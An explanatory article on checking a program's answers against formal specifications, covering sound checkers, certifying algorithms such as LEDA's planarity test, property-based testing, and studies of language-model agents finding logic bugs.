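# Checking a program's answers against a formal specification

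## What it means to check an answer against a specification

Answer checking lets people rely on a program's answers without relying on the program itself. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. A second program, the checker, compares every answer with the specification, and the user keeps only the answers that pass. Computer scientists developed the idea alongside testing and mathematical proof, two other ways of dealing with faulty software. Answer checking works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the program that produced the answers.

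A user who types in x and gets back y usually cannot tell whether y is right, as McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey of programs that justify their own output. Early Intel Pentium processors, for example, sometimes returned wrong quotients, which *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) attributes to five entries missing from the lookup table they used for division. For 4195835 divided by 3145727, the chip returned 1.333739068902. That number looks plausible, but multiplying it by 3145727, as the programming column *Undocumented Corner* did, gives 4195579, which is 256 too low. A user can find the error this way without knowing how the chip divides or what the right quotient is.

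### Programs and specifications

For this purpose, a program is a function that takes an input x from a set X and returns an output y from a set Y. A specification is a relation ψ(x, y) that is true exactly when y is an acceptable answer to x. A relation works better than a function here because one input can have several acceptable answers. For example, if the task is to find a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, both 7 and 13 are acceptable.

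The standard example is sorting. The input is a list a of N numbers and the output is a list b of the same length. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, specify the task with two conditions:

- b is in non-decreasing order, so b(i) ≤ b(i + 1) for every i from 1 to N − 1;
- b is a permutation of a, so it contains the same numbers, each as often as a does.

The sorting specification is declarative, meaning that it describes the answer and leaves the method open. A sorting procedure gives the steps. Bubblesort, for instance, walks along the list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping any two that are in the wrong order, so that each walk moves the largest remaining number to its place at the end. Because the specification doesn't depend on the method, a single checker works for bubblesort and every other sorting program, including those nobody has written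 yet.

A sorting program's output must be in non-decreasing order and must be a permutation of the input. For the input (3, 1, 2), the wrong answers (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 2) each meet only one of these conditions. McConnell and colleagues mention checking only the order as a common pitfall. It is tempting because checking the order takes just one pass of N − 1 comparisons, whereas comparing the contents of two lists is about as hard as sorting them if the checker has only the lists. One remedy is to have the sorting program supply a certificate, which is extra output that records where each number came from. Another, which McConnell and colleagues credit to Gerhard Goos, is to let the program move numbers only through a swap routine, which takes less than three lines in most languages and is easy to prove correct. Swapping can't add or remove numbers, so the checker only has to check the order.

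Many programs work only on inputs of a certain kind. The assumption about the input is the precondition, φ(x), and the requirement on the output, given that assumption, is the postcondition, ψ(x, y). The precondition of binary search, for example, is that the array is in increasing order. Binary search looks for a number by repeatedly comparing it with the middle entry and discarding half of the array. If it searches (7, 2, 9) for 7, it compares 7 with 2, discards the left half, compares 7 with 9, and reports that 7 is absent. The program has no fault, since the input broke the precondition. Binary search could not find every such violation without reading the whole array, which it is designed to avoid. A user who relies on the postcondition therefore has to know from another source that the precondition holds.

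This way of describing programs goes back to the 1960s. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd showed how to prove that if a program's initial values satisfy one relation, its final values will satisfy another. Two years later, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare gave logical rules for such proofs and introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum proposed checking the results of individual runs instead, which he developed into an approach with Sampath Kannan in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989).

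P{Q}R requires R to hold only if Q finishes. Hoare's worked example is a program that divides n by d through repeated subtraction, and R is the condition that n = d·q + r with r < d, where q is the quotient and r the remainder. If d is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, but P{Q}R is still true because no run ends with a wrong quotient. Computer scientists call this partial correctness, meaning that any answer the program gives is right, but it may never give one.

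### Testing, answer checking and formal verification

A tester runs the program on some chosen inputs and compares the outputs with answers already known from another source. A failed test reveals a fault if the expected answer was right. A passed test shows that the program worked on that input. Concluding that it also works on untested inputs is extrapolation, though often reasonable.

The Pentium shows how misleading extrapolating from tests can be. Pratt puts its error rate at one in 9 billion double-precision divisions, assuming random data. A million random tests would have had about one chance in 9,000 of finding the fault, yet a chip that did nothing but divide would have produced a wrong quotient about every 75 minutes. McConnell and colleagues also object that known answers can be scarce. If a program is the first to solve some problem, or is much faster than earlier programs, there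 may be nothing to compare its outputs with except on small inputs. With a checker, a tester can try any input.

Answer checking applies to every actual run, in daily use as well as in the laboratory. If a trustworthy checker accepts an answer, the answer is right for that input. McConnell and colleagues call this instance correctness and stress that it does not show whether the program will be right on the next input. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, list as an advantage that one check catches errors whether they arise in the software, the operating system or the hardware. However, checking adds computation to every run, and it finds an error only when someone already needs the answer.

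Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input that satisfies the precondition. The proof is finished before anyone uses the program, so individual runs need no check. It can also establish that the program always terminates with an answer, which checking cannot do. A controller that must respond within a fixed time needs that kind of guarantee, or a safe fallback for when a checker rejects its output.

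A proof is about the program's text, and it carries over to the running machine only if the compiler and the processor behave as the proof assumes. Hoare wrote that even if the program, its compiler and the hardware design were all proved correct, the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results. A verified program that used division could still have gone wrong on a faulty Pentium. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof ran to about 10,000 lines and took experts more than a person-year. Automation can reduce this work, but it has a theoretical limit, because Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, even whether the program halts.

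### Why a sound checker is enough

A checker takes one input x and one output y, and accepts or rejects the pair. It is sound if it never accepts an answer that violates the specification. In symbols, for every x that satisfies φ(x), if the checker C accepts (x, y), then ψ(x, y) is true. A sound checker may still reject correct answers, and a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless.

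Now take any program Q and wrap it as follows.

1. Run Q on the input x, and call the result y.
2. Run the checker C on x and y.
3. If C accepts, return y. Otherwise report failure.

Suppose the wrapped program returns an answer y for an input x that satisfies the precondition. It returns an answer only if C accepts it, and C is sound, so ψ(x, y) is true and y is acceptable. This proof requires no assumption about how Q arrived at y. Q may have many bugs, it may be a neural network making a guess, or an attacker may have tampered with it. McConnell and colleagues observe that if a tampered program's answer passes the check, the user still has a correct result and no reason to care about the tampering.

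The argument does not guarantee an answer. Q may run forever, Q may return a wrong answer that C rejects, or C may reject a right answer. A time limit turns an endless run into a reported failure. Bartsch and Goerigk (2001), in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, use Hoare's terms to say that the wrapped program is partially correct, even though the original may have no correctness guarantee.

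For the three steps to work, C has to see the original x. A sorting program that overwrote its input with zeros and then returned a list of zeros would pass a comparison with the overwritten list, which is why McConnell and colleagues suggest that the checker keep a private copy of the input. Q must also be unable to alter C, or to change y between the check and the return.

Bartsch and Goerigk applied the argument to Relais Master, an industrial expert system developed by the German company DTK. An expert system is an AI program that uses encoded knowledge and rules of thumb to do a specialist's task. In 2001, many German railway systems still ran on relays, and engineers had to recertify each physical device at regular intervals. Relais Master used a description of the circuit to compute a test plan, a list of electrical measurements for a robot to make between terminals, each with the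 relays set in a particular way.

A test plan had to expose every defect in any relay contact, connector or terminal. It was also supposed to switch the relays as seldom as possible, because the estimated number of switchings largely determined when the next maintenance was due. Finding a plan that did both took heuristics that were hard to verify, but only the first requirement mattered for safety, and it was much easier to check. The checker assumes that every measurement in the plan succeeds and derives what that implies about each part of the circuit. It accepts the plan only if the measurements test every part individually. For example, their success must imply that each relay contact conducts when closed and isolates when open.

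Bartsch and Goerigk used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the checker accepts no plan with a gap. They did not change the expert system, and ran the checker as a separate program on text copies of the circuit and the plan. They did not need to prove that the checker accepts every good plan, because wrongly rejecting a plan wastes time but endangers nobody. A plan with needless switching would pass, because the specification did not cover switching. They also simplified the circuits by leaving out diodes, resistors and capacitors, so the guarantee applies to relay groups without them.

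Namjoshi and Zuck describe this arrangement as a transfer of trust from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified checker. The transfer is useful only if the checker is easier to trust than the program. Kompella and Adleman note that every computable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for the same problem and compares the two outputs. But anyone who has a program known to be correct can use it instead. They therefore require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, which rules out recomputing the answer.

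The transfer has become more attractive now that AI systems write more code than people can read line by line. Careful reading is one of the main ways programmers trust each other's work, but the argument for the wrapped program does not depend on anyone having read Q. A model might write fifty lines to sort a list or fifty thousand, and the person relying on the output would still need to read only the same checker and specification carefully. Checking answers against the specification does not reveal mistakes in the specification itself. If its author forgot the permutation condition, a sound checker will accept (1, 1, 1) as the sorted form of (3, 1, 2).

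## Complete specifications and partial properties

The value of a sound checker's approval depends on which answers the specification accepts. For an input x, these answers form the set A(x) of all y for which ψ(x, y) is true. A smaller set means a stronger specification. An extra condition can remove answers from A(x) but never add any.

Suppose a program has to sort (2, 1), and its output can only be a list of at most two numbers, each 1 or 2. Only (1, 2) is correct among the seven possible outputs, which are the empty list, (1), (2), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2).

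| Requirement on the output | Lists it accepts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 7 |
| Non-decreasing | empty, (1), (2), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 6 |
| Non-decreasing and as long as the input | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 3 |
| Non-decreasing and a permutation of the input | (1, 2) | 1 |

The order condition eliminates only (2, 1). Even the empty list meets it, because it has no neighbours to be out of order, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass every time. The number of wrong answers that meet the condition grows quickly with the length of the list. If the input is the numbers 1 to 10 in some order, 92,378 lists of ten numbers from that range are non-decreasing, and only one of them is correct.

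For a sorting program, "the output is non-decreasing" is a property because every correct answer meets it, though some wrong answers do too. Adding the condition that the output is a permutation of the input gives a complete specification, which accepts every correct answer and no others. An answer that violates a property is certainly wrong, but one that meets it may still be wrong, and how likely that is depends on the mistakes the program tends to make.

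A specification can also be too strong. If it requires "strictly increasing" output instead of "non-decreasing", the example above still works because (1, 2) passes. But for the input (2, 2), the postcondition rejects the only correct answer, (2, 2). The permutation condition rules out every other output, so A(x) is empty and no program can satisfy the specification. Users tend to notice this kind of error because the checker rejects correct answers.

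An error in the precondition is harder to notice. Suppose a programmer stores the numbers in a set, which keeps only one copy of each, and adds the precondition that no number occurs twice. The specification is now φ(x) ⇒ ψ(x, y), which means that if the precondition holds, so must the postcondition. When φ(x) is false, the implication is true whatever y is. For the input (2, 2), all seven lists are now acceptable, including the (2) that the program returns. The extra precondition weakens the specification, although it looks like an added requirement. If most real inputs contain repeats, the guarantee covers few of them, and a checker that tests only φ(x) ⇒ ψ(x, y) will never report an error.

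### Answers that a program leaves out

Some programs give several answers to one question, and then a user may also care whether any are missing. Logic programming has a precise vocabulary for this. In this style of programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the system derives what follows from them. Drabent and Miłkowska, in *Proving Correctness and Completeness of Normal Programs*, use the example of APPEND, a program that joins two lists. In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, it has two rules:

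- app([], L, L) holds for every L, so joining the empty list to L gives L.
- app([H|K], L, [H|M]) holds if app(K, L, M) does. Here [H|K] is a list whose first element is H and whose remainder is K. To join it to L, join K to L and put H in front.

The user poses a query with unknowns in it, and the system looks for values that make the query follow from the rules. For app([a], [b], M), it finds that M is [a, b]. A "computed answer" is the query with these values filled in, here app([a], [b], [a, b]). The same program can also find the pairs of lists that join to make [a, b]. The query for this is app(K, L, [a, b]), and its three computed answers are app([], [a, b], [a, b]), app([a], [b], [a, b]) and app([a, b], [], [a, b]).

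In logic programming, a "correct answer" also means one that follows logically from the program's rules, even if the programmer wrote the wrong rules. The computed answers and the correct answers are the same for programs without negation, but the usual search procedure misses some correct answers when a program uses negation.

Whether the rules themselves are right is a question about the program and its specification. Drabent and Miłkowska call a program correct if every answer it gives satisfies the specification, and complete if it gives every answer that the specification requires. (A complete program is therefore something different from a complete specification.) They argue that the two requirements usually call for two specifications, because there are usually answers that nobody needs and nobody minds. APPEND gives one: its first rule holds for any L, so app([], 1, 1) follows, although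 1 is not a list. In terms of sets, the program's answers should lie between a smaller set and a larger one:

required answers ⊆ answers given ⊆ allowed answers

For APPEND, an answer app(k, l, m) is allowed if k or l is not a list, or if m is the list made of k followed by l. This allows app([], 1, 1), since 1 is not a list. The required answers can be just those in which k and l are lists and m is k followed by l. Anyone using a single specification for both purposes would have to decide whether app([], 1, 1) is right, which the two authors say "brings substantial and unnecessary complications".

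APPEND is correct if each of its rules agrees with the specification, because every answer follows from those rules. The first rule agrees because the empty list followed by L is L. The second agrees because, if K followed by L is M, then adding H to the front of K adds H to the front of M. Without the second rule, the program would still be correct by the same proof, but it would be incomplete because it could join only the empty list to another list.

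A checker that examines computed answers one at a time has the same limitation. If the program returned only two of the three ways to split [a, b], both would pass, and if it returned none, the checker would have nothing to examine. To detect missing answers, the checker needs a fact about the whole collection, such as that a list of n elements splits in n + 1 ways. A specification can include such a fact if it treats the entire collection as the output y, but then somebody has to know what makes a collection complete.

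Missing answers matter most when the user hopes the program will find none. In *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog*, Norris and Triska (2024) formalised the "3+3" protocol, which doctors commonly use to find a tolerable dose of a new cancer drug. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a severe toxic reaction, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up if none of them reacts severely. If two or more patients react severely to a dose, it is too high, and the trial goes back to the dose below until six patients have had it. The recommended dose is the highest at which at most one patient in six reacted severely.

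Their program declares which decisions doctors would regret instead of listing these steps. For example, they would regret raising the dose unless at least three patients had received the current one and at most a sixth of them had reacted severely. The program chooses only from decisions that could not lead to regret, raising the dose if possible, otherwise keeping it the same, and otherwise lowering it. The protocol's steps follow from these declarations.

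Norris and Triska then queried the program for a dangerous trial, one that recommends a dose at or above a level where two or more patients had reacted severely. For trials of up to eight doses, the search took just under ten minutes and returned "false", meaning that no such trial exists. That conclusion follows only if the search covers every trial, so they kept to a restricted part of Prolog in which a query either produces every solution or stops with an error.

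The guarantee covers the rules as Norris and Triska wrote them down, which might differ from the rules doctors follow. They print all 46 courses that a trial with two doses can take so that readers can compare the two. Querying the program also exposed a gap in a published prose version of the rules, under which the dose goes up after one reaction in six patients. Suppose that none of three patients reacts at dose 1 and two of three react at dose 2. The trial returns to dose 1 and treats three more patients, one of whom reacts, making one reaction in six. The prose rule alone would send the next patients back to dose 2, which has just proved too toxic. The rule should apply only if nobody has yet received the higher dose. The Prolog version stops at this point and recommends dose 1.

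### When there is no complete specification to check against

The rules for joining lists and escalating doses can fit on a page. For many programs, nobody can write such rules, or nobody can tell whether a given answer obeys them. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any source of the correct output for a given input. Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don’t know the right answer*, describes an engine he built for a food journal. It takes a record of what a person ate and which symptoms followed, and lists the foods that might have caused them. The requirement is easy to state, but the user wants the list because they don't know which foods caused the symptoms, and the developer doesn't know either.

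A common response is to save the program's current output and fail any later run that differs. Leth points out that this only preserves the current answer, which may be wrong. He instead invented journals, choosing in advance which food caused the symptoms, and checked whether the engine found it. This gives an oracle for the invented journals, but its usefulness depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

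For a well-defined algorithm, a tester can often build an oracle by writing a second version that is slow but simple, and comparing the two. The second version's speed matters little because it runs only during testing. The programmer matklad (2026) recommends this method in *Finding Bugs* and applies random testing to a fault in a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern matches either any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". In the text "zabb" it should match all four letters, but an older version of the library returned just "b". The test program found this bug and another one in the same version. As matklad stresses, the case is weak evidence for the method's power, since the author already knew which bug to look for. The second bug is better evidence because nobody had pointed it out beforehand.

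Some tasks have no single right answer that a slow version of the program could compute. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of serving engines, the software that runs a language model for many users at once. Many different responses to a prompt can be acceptable, so testers can only check properties.

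Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program. For example, no program should corrupt its own memory, and a tool can look for violations of that rule without information about the program's purpose. "Every voter can only vote once" applies only to a voting system. A program can have every universal property and still compute the wrong thing, so finding wrong results requires knowing what that program should do.

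### Property-based testing

Property-based testing uses one property to produce many tests. The tester supplies the property P and a generator, which is code that produces random valid inputs. Naziri and colleagues define the goal as finding out whether P(x, f(x)) is true for every input x that satisfies the precondition, where f is the program. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test uses a sample. The best-known libraries are QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python.

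The sorting program that keeps its numbers in a set loses repeats. The tester checks whether its output is as long as the input.

1. The generator draws a random list of whole numbers, which may be empty or contain negative numbers and repeats.
2. The library runs the program on the list and evaluates the property. If it holds, the library draws another list, and Hypothesis stops after 100 by default.
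3. Suppose one of the lists is (14, −3, 8, 14). The program returns (−3, 8, 14), which has three numbers instead of four, so the property fails.
4. The library now shrinks the input. It removes numbers or makes them smaller, and keeps a change only if the test still fails. It ends with something like (0, 0).

Shrinking matters because the original failing input may be long and messy. If a sorting program's failing input shrinks to (0, 0), anyone who sees it will immediately suspect the repeated values.

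The same test would have passed if the tester had checked only the order of the output. The tester also has to choose the generator as carefully as the property. If the generator drew each number independently from a range of billions, it would hardly ever produce a repeat, and the length property would pass too. Even with a good property and a good generator, 100 passing tests cover at most 100 inputs, whereas a formal proof of the same property would cover every possible input.

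A metamorphic relation links two runs of a program. The tester changes the input in a known way and states how the output should change, without knowing what either output should be. Naziri and colleagues mention an example for cronie, a program that starts jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, a schedule that begins with "@weekly" means the same as one that begins with "0 0 * * 0", or midnight on Sunday. A test can give cronie one job with each version and compare the times at which they run. If the times differ, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. The test would still pass if cronie wrongly ran both jobs on Monday.

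Such relations are well suited to serving engines. For example, the response to a request should not depend on which other users' requests the engine processes alongside it. A tester can check this by sending the same request alongside different ones and comparing the responses, without having to decide what a good response would be.

### How many bugs the properties find

Thinking of properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which may be why many projects have few such tests. Language models can now do much of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, propose properties, test them with Hypothesis and reconsider each failure before reporting it. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be real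 bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. Naziri and colleagues note that these 50 came from the 80% of reports that a model had ranked highest, so the share among all 984 may be lower. Of the 21 top-scoring reports, 86% were real bugs and 81% were both real and worth reporting.

The companion article *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* follows five reports that the same researchers sent to the packages' maintainers. One concerned a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should always be positive, but the agent found that some were negative. This property is an extremely weak specification, since a function that always returned 1 would satisfy it, but it was enough to expose a numerical fault. The maintainers merged a fix that lowered the relative error by nearly ten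 orders of magnitude.

Another of the five reports was mistaken. The agent tested a function that computes the date of Easter and found that, under the Julian calendar, the date did not always fall on a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems. A property test fails when the program and the property are inconsistent, and here the property was wrong. Language models make similar mistakes when they write complete specifications.

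Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent to software other than Python libraries, including databases, compilers and system software. Running on Claude Opus 5, it examined 742 features of ten programs. The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet answered the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The other 65 were new, and maintainers had fixed 23 of them.

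Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or endless runs. In the other 156, the program finished normally but gave a wrong result, which a tool that only detects crashes would miss. One of these came from cronie, where "*/2" in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so a job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent turned the manual's rules into a 92-line Python program and compared its output with cronie's list of upcoming runs, which included midnight on a Monday.

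The rejection rate of 3 in 180 is weak evidence of how often the raw tests are right, because a language model first discarded the failures it classified as false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. When they examined 30 unfiltered failures from another part of the study, they found that 9 (30%) were genuine, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Someone still has to separate the genuine bugs from the false alarms. The documentation stated 78% of the properties that the agent tested, so the agent was mostly checking whether programs behave as documented.

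Counts of confirmed bugs do not show how many bugs the tests missed, because nobody knows the total. *PBT-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting bugs. Its 100 problems, drawn from 40 Python libraries, contain faults that violate a documented property but that the libraries' own tests do not detect. The best AI agent found 83% of them. Different models missed different bugs, and eight models, each run with two sets of instructions, together reliably found 99.5%. This suggests that running several models is worth the cost when a missed bug would be expensive. The benchmark does not include bugs that break only unwritten rules, though, and real bugs are often of that kind.

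More bug reports do not automatically mean better software. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), who has worked on property-based testing for six years, describes filing more than 500 reports in a month and beginning to wonder about their value. He reasoned that if billions of people had never run into these bugs, perhaps they were not that important. A property treats all its violations alike, so it doesn't help maintainers decide which to fix first.

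### Finding logic bugs without a general oracle

A crash announces itself in the same way in every program, which makes crashes a convenient thing for automatic tools to look for. Logic bugs offer no such signal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as conflicts between a program's behaviour and its invariants, the often unwritten rules about how it should work. The study compared four ways of using a language model to find them:

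- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code, forms hypotheses about where it might break a rule, and tries them out.
- In informal correctness proofs, the model argues step by step that the code is right, without a tool that checks the argument. A step that fails may point to a bug.
- In fuzzing, a tool runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs, and the model assists it.
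- In symbolic execution, a tool treats the input as an unknown, works out which conditions lead down each path through the code, and solves them for an input that breaks a rule. The model directs the tool.

The researchers collected 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in a library for PNG images, and four in two data-compression programs. They gave the model, Claude Mythos 5, the unrepaired code. In the "blind" trials it had to work out the invariant itself, while in the "informed" trials the researchers told it the invariant. Each method had three attempts per bug, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. A bug counted as found if any submitted input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

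| Method | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found when told the invariant (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

Knowing the rule greatly improved the two methods that rely on reading and reasoning. Code review found all but one of the bugs, up from about half, and informal proofs found all 21, up from eight. Much of the difficulty in the blind trials must therefore have been working out what the code was supposed to do. But the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke, and the search is harder for a tester who starts with a long list of rules, most of which the code obeys.

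Fuzzing and symbolic execution gained little from the same information. In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two. Because 17 of the 21 bugs came from two projects, the exact ranking might change on other software, but the gap between the methods is wide enough that the broad pattern would probably stay the same.

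Newer models also need less help. When the team repeated the blind code review with nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, four more than Mythos 5. To some extent, then, models are learning to supply the missing specification themselves.

Each bug already had a repair, so Anthropic could score the model using the repaired program as an oracle, which a tester in the field cannot do. The oracle reliably shows whether an input triggers the bug, but not whether the model understood the rule. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected sound reasoning. In a separate search without known answers, they found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security component Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel. These bugs have no repaired version yet, and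 before anyone can write one, the maintainers have to agree that their software should follow the rule the model inferred.

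## Answers that come with a certificate

Even with a complete specification, checking an answer can take as long as finding it. For example, if a program computes the greatest common divisor g of a and b, its postcondition requires that g divide both a and b, and that no larger number do so. Two divisions check the first requirement. The second covers every larger number, and trying them one by one would usually take far longer than computing g.

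McConnell and colleagues show that a checker that sees only a "yes" or "no" answer must do about as much work as the program that produced it. They argue that if a checker could judge the answer much faster than any program could find it, anyone could solve the problem faster than any program can by giving the checker both answers and keeping the one it accepted.

The remedy is to give the checker more to look at. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate w along with its answer y, and the checker evaluates a validation function V(x, y, w), which is either true or false. For every x that satisfies the precondition, V must obey

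V(x, y, w) ⇒ ψ(x, y).

If y is wrong, no w can make V true. The checker accepts y only if V is true, so it is sound, and the earlier argument about wrapping an untrusted program applies unchanged.

If the answer y is right but the certificate w is wrong, the checker rejects. The user loses a correct answer, but the developer learns of a fault. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues point out in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, the report of a June 2025 seminar, that this helps with debugging. A program sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and its certificate can expose the fault when a test that checks only the answer would pass.

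McConnell and colleagues also want V to be easy to evaluate and the implication to have a short proof that the user can follow. They describe two useless choices of V. If V is ψ itself, the implication is trivial, but evaluating V means solving the original problem. If w is a complete record of the program's run and V only confirms that the program ran that way, V is easy to evaluate, but the implication amounts to the claim that the program is correct, which the user didn't want to assume. Practical certificates fall between these two. Bjørner and colleagues write that a more expressive format keeps certificates short but needs a more complicated checker.

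### Sorting, two-colouring and common divisors

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a sorting certificate π that lists where each number in the output b was in the input a, so that b(i) = a(π(i)) for every i. For the input (3, 1, 2) and the output (1, 2, 3), π is (2, 3, 1), because 1 was second in the input, 2 was third and 3 was first. Producing π takes little extra work. Bubblesort, for example, can start with π = (1, 2, …, N) and make the same swaps on π as on the list.

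The checker goes through b once to confirm the order, and then goes through π. For each i it tests three things:

- π(i) is a whole number from 1 to N;
- a(π(i)) equals b(i);
- no earlier entry of π had the same value.

For the last test, the checker keeps a row of N boxes and ticks box π(i) for each entry i in turn. If the box is already ticked, the checker rejects the answer. The wrong answer (1, 1, 1) with π = (2, 2, 2) passes the first two tests but fails the third at the second entry. The whole check takes time proportional to N, while sorting by comparisons takes time proportional to N log N in general.

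The next example is a program that tests whether a graph is bipartite. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. It is bipartite if one can colour every vertex red or blue so that each edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. The certificate for a "yes" is the colouring, and the certificate for a "no" is a closed route with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle. The colours would have to alternate along the route, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours.

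A small change to the usual algorithm produces both certificates. For a connected graph, it works as follows.

1. Colour any vertex red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. Record which vertex each one got its colour from.
2. Look at every edge. If each joins two different colours, return the colouring.
3. Otherwise take an edge whose ends u and v have the same colour, and trace the recorded steps from u and from v back to the start. Each step changes the colour, so the two traces are both even or both odd in length, and their total is even. The edge between u and v makes the route odd.

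To trust a particular "no", the user only needs to understand why an odd closed route rules out a two-colouring. The converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd closed route, guarantees that the program can always find a certificate, but the user doesn't need to know it.

The certificate that g is the greatest common divisor of a and b is a pair of integers s and t with s·a + t·b = g. Suppose the program returns 7 as the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35, along with s = 2 and t = −5. The checker confirms that 7 divides both numbers and that 2·91 − 5·35 = 182 − 175 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 also divides 2·91 − 5·35, which is 7, so no common divisor is larger than 7.

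Both tests are necessary. The number 14 equals 4·91 − 10·35, but it doesn't divide 91. The number 1 divides both, but no s and t give 1, because every s·91 + t·35 is a multiple of 7. Euclid's algorithm finds g through repeated division with remainder, here 91 = 2·35 + 21, then 35 = 21 + 14, then 21 = 14 + 7. The extended version also works back through these equations to find s and t:

7 = 21 − 14 = 2·21 − 35 = 2·91 − 5·35.

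### The planarity bug in LEDA

Certificates became a design rule for software largely because of one bug. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher started LEDA, a library of algorithms for graphs and geometry, in 1989. Two years later they added a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any edges crossing. The test used a well-known algorithm by Hopcroft and Tarjan, and its developers had tried it on a small number of graphs. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug.

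The program implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly. McConnell and colleagues note that users had accepted the answer "non-planar" without proof partly because they knew the algorithm's reputation. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should prove its answers in a way the user can easily check. Their test already supplied an embedding when it answered "planar", so they needed a certificate only for "non-planar".

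By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar graph contains K5 or K3,3, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. K5 has five vertices that are all neighbours of each other. K3,3 has two groups of three vertices, and each vertex's neighbours are the three in the other group. A certificate that a graph is non-planar shows where one of these two occurs in it.

This proves the answer because neither K5 nor K3,3 can be drawn without crossings. A connected graph drawn without crossings satisfies Euler's formula, n + f = m + 2, where n is the number of vertices, m the number of edges and f the number of faces. The faces are the regions between the edges, including the outside. K5 has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so it would need 7 faces. But each face has at least three edges around it, and each edge borders at most two faces, so there can be at most 20/3 faces, which rounds down to 6. K3,3 has 6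 vertices and 9 edges, so it would need 5 faces. It is bipartite, so each face has at least four edges around it, and there can be at most 18/4 faces, which rounds down to 4. Adding vertices along the edges of either graph doesn't make it possible to draw without crossings.

For the answer "planar", LEDA's certificate lists each vertex's neighbours in counterclockwise order. A drawing would be a more natural certificate, but checking it for crossings in linear time is not trivial. To check the lists, the checker walks along the edges. When it arrives at v from u, it leaves towards the neighbour that follows u in v's list, and it continues until it would repeat its first step. It starts new walks until it has used every edge once in each direction. It then counts the walks as f and tests whether n + f = m + 2, where n is the number of vertices and m the number of edges. For a connected graph,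 this equation holds exactly when the lists fit a drawing without crossings.

For example, a square with both diagonals has 4 vertices and 6 edges, and it is planar because one diagonal can go around the outside. The lists from that drawing give 4 closed walks, and 4 + 4 = 6 + 2. If the program instead numbered the vertices and listed every vertex's neighbours in numerical order, the checker would find only 2 walks. It would then reject the certificate because 4 + 2 does not equal 6 + 2, even though the answer "planar" was right.

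Mehlhorn and Näher first found Kuratowski graphs by going through the edges and deleting each one whose removal left the graph non-planar. This took quadratic time, while the planarity test alone took linear time. They later found a linear method, though McConnell and colleagues still put the slowdown from certification at a factor of 2 to 10 for planarity. The planarity program has about 900 lines, and its two checkers have 35 and 95.

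They went on to make many other LEDA algorithms certifying. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that by 2010 nobody had found an error in the library's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. This is the developers' own account. They had also rewritten the algorithms, so certificates may not be the only reason for the lack of errors. Designing the checkers also revealed unstated preconditions. For instance, an early routine for splitting a graph into strongly linked parts assumed that every vertex had at least one edge.

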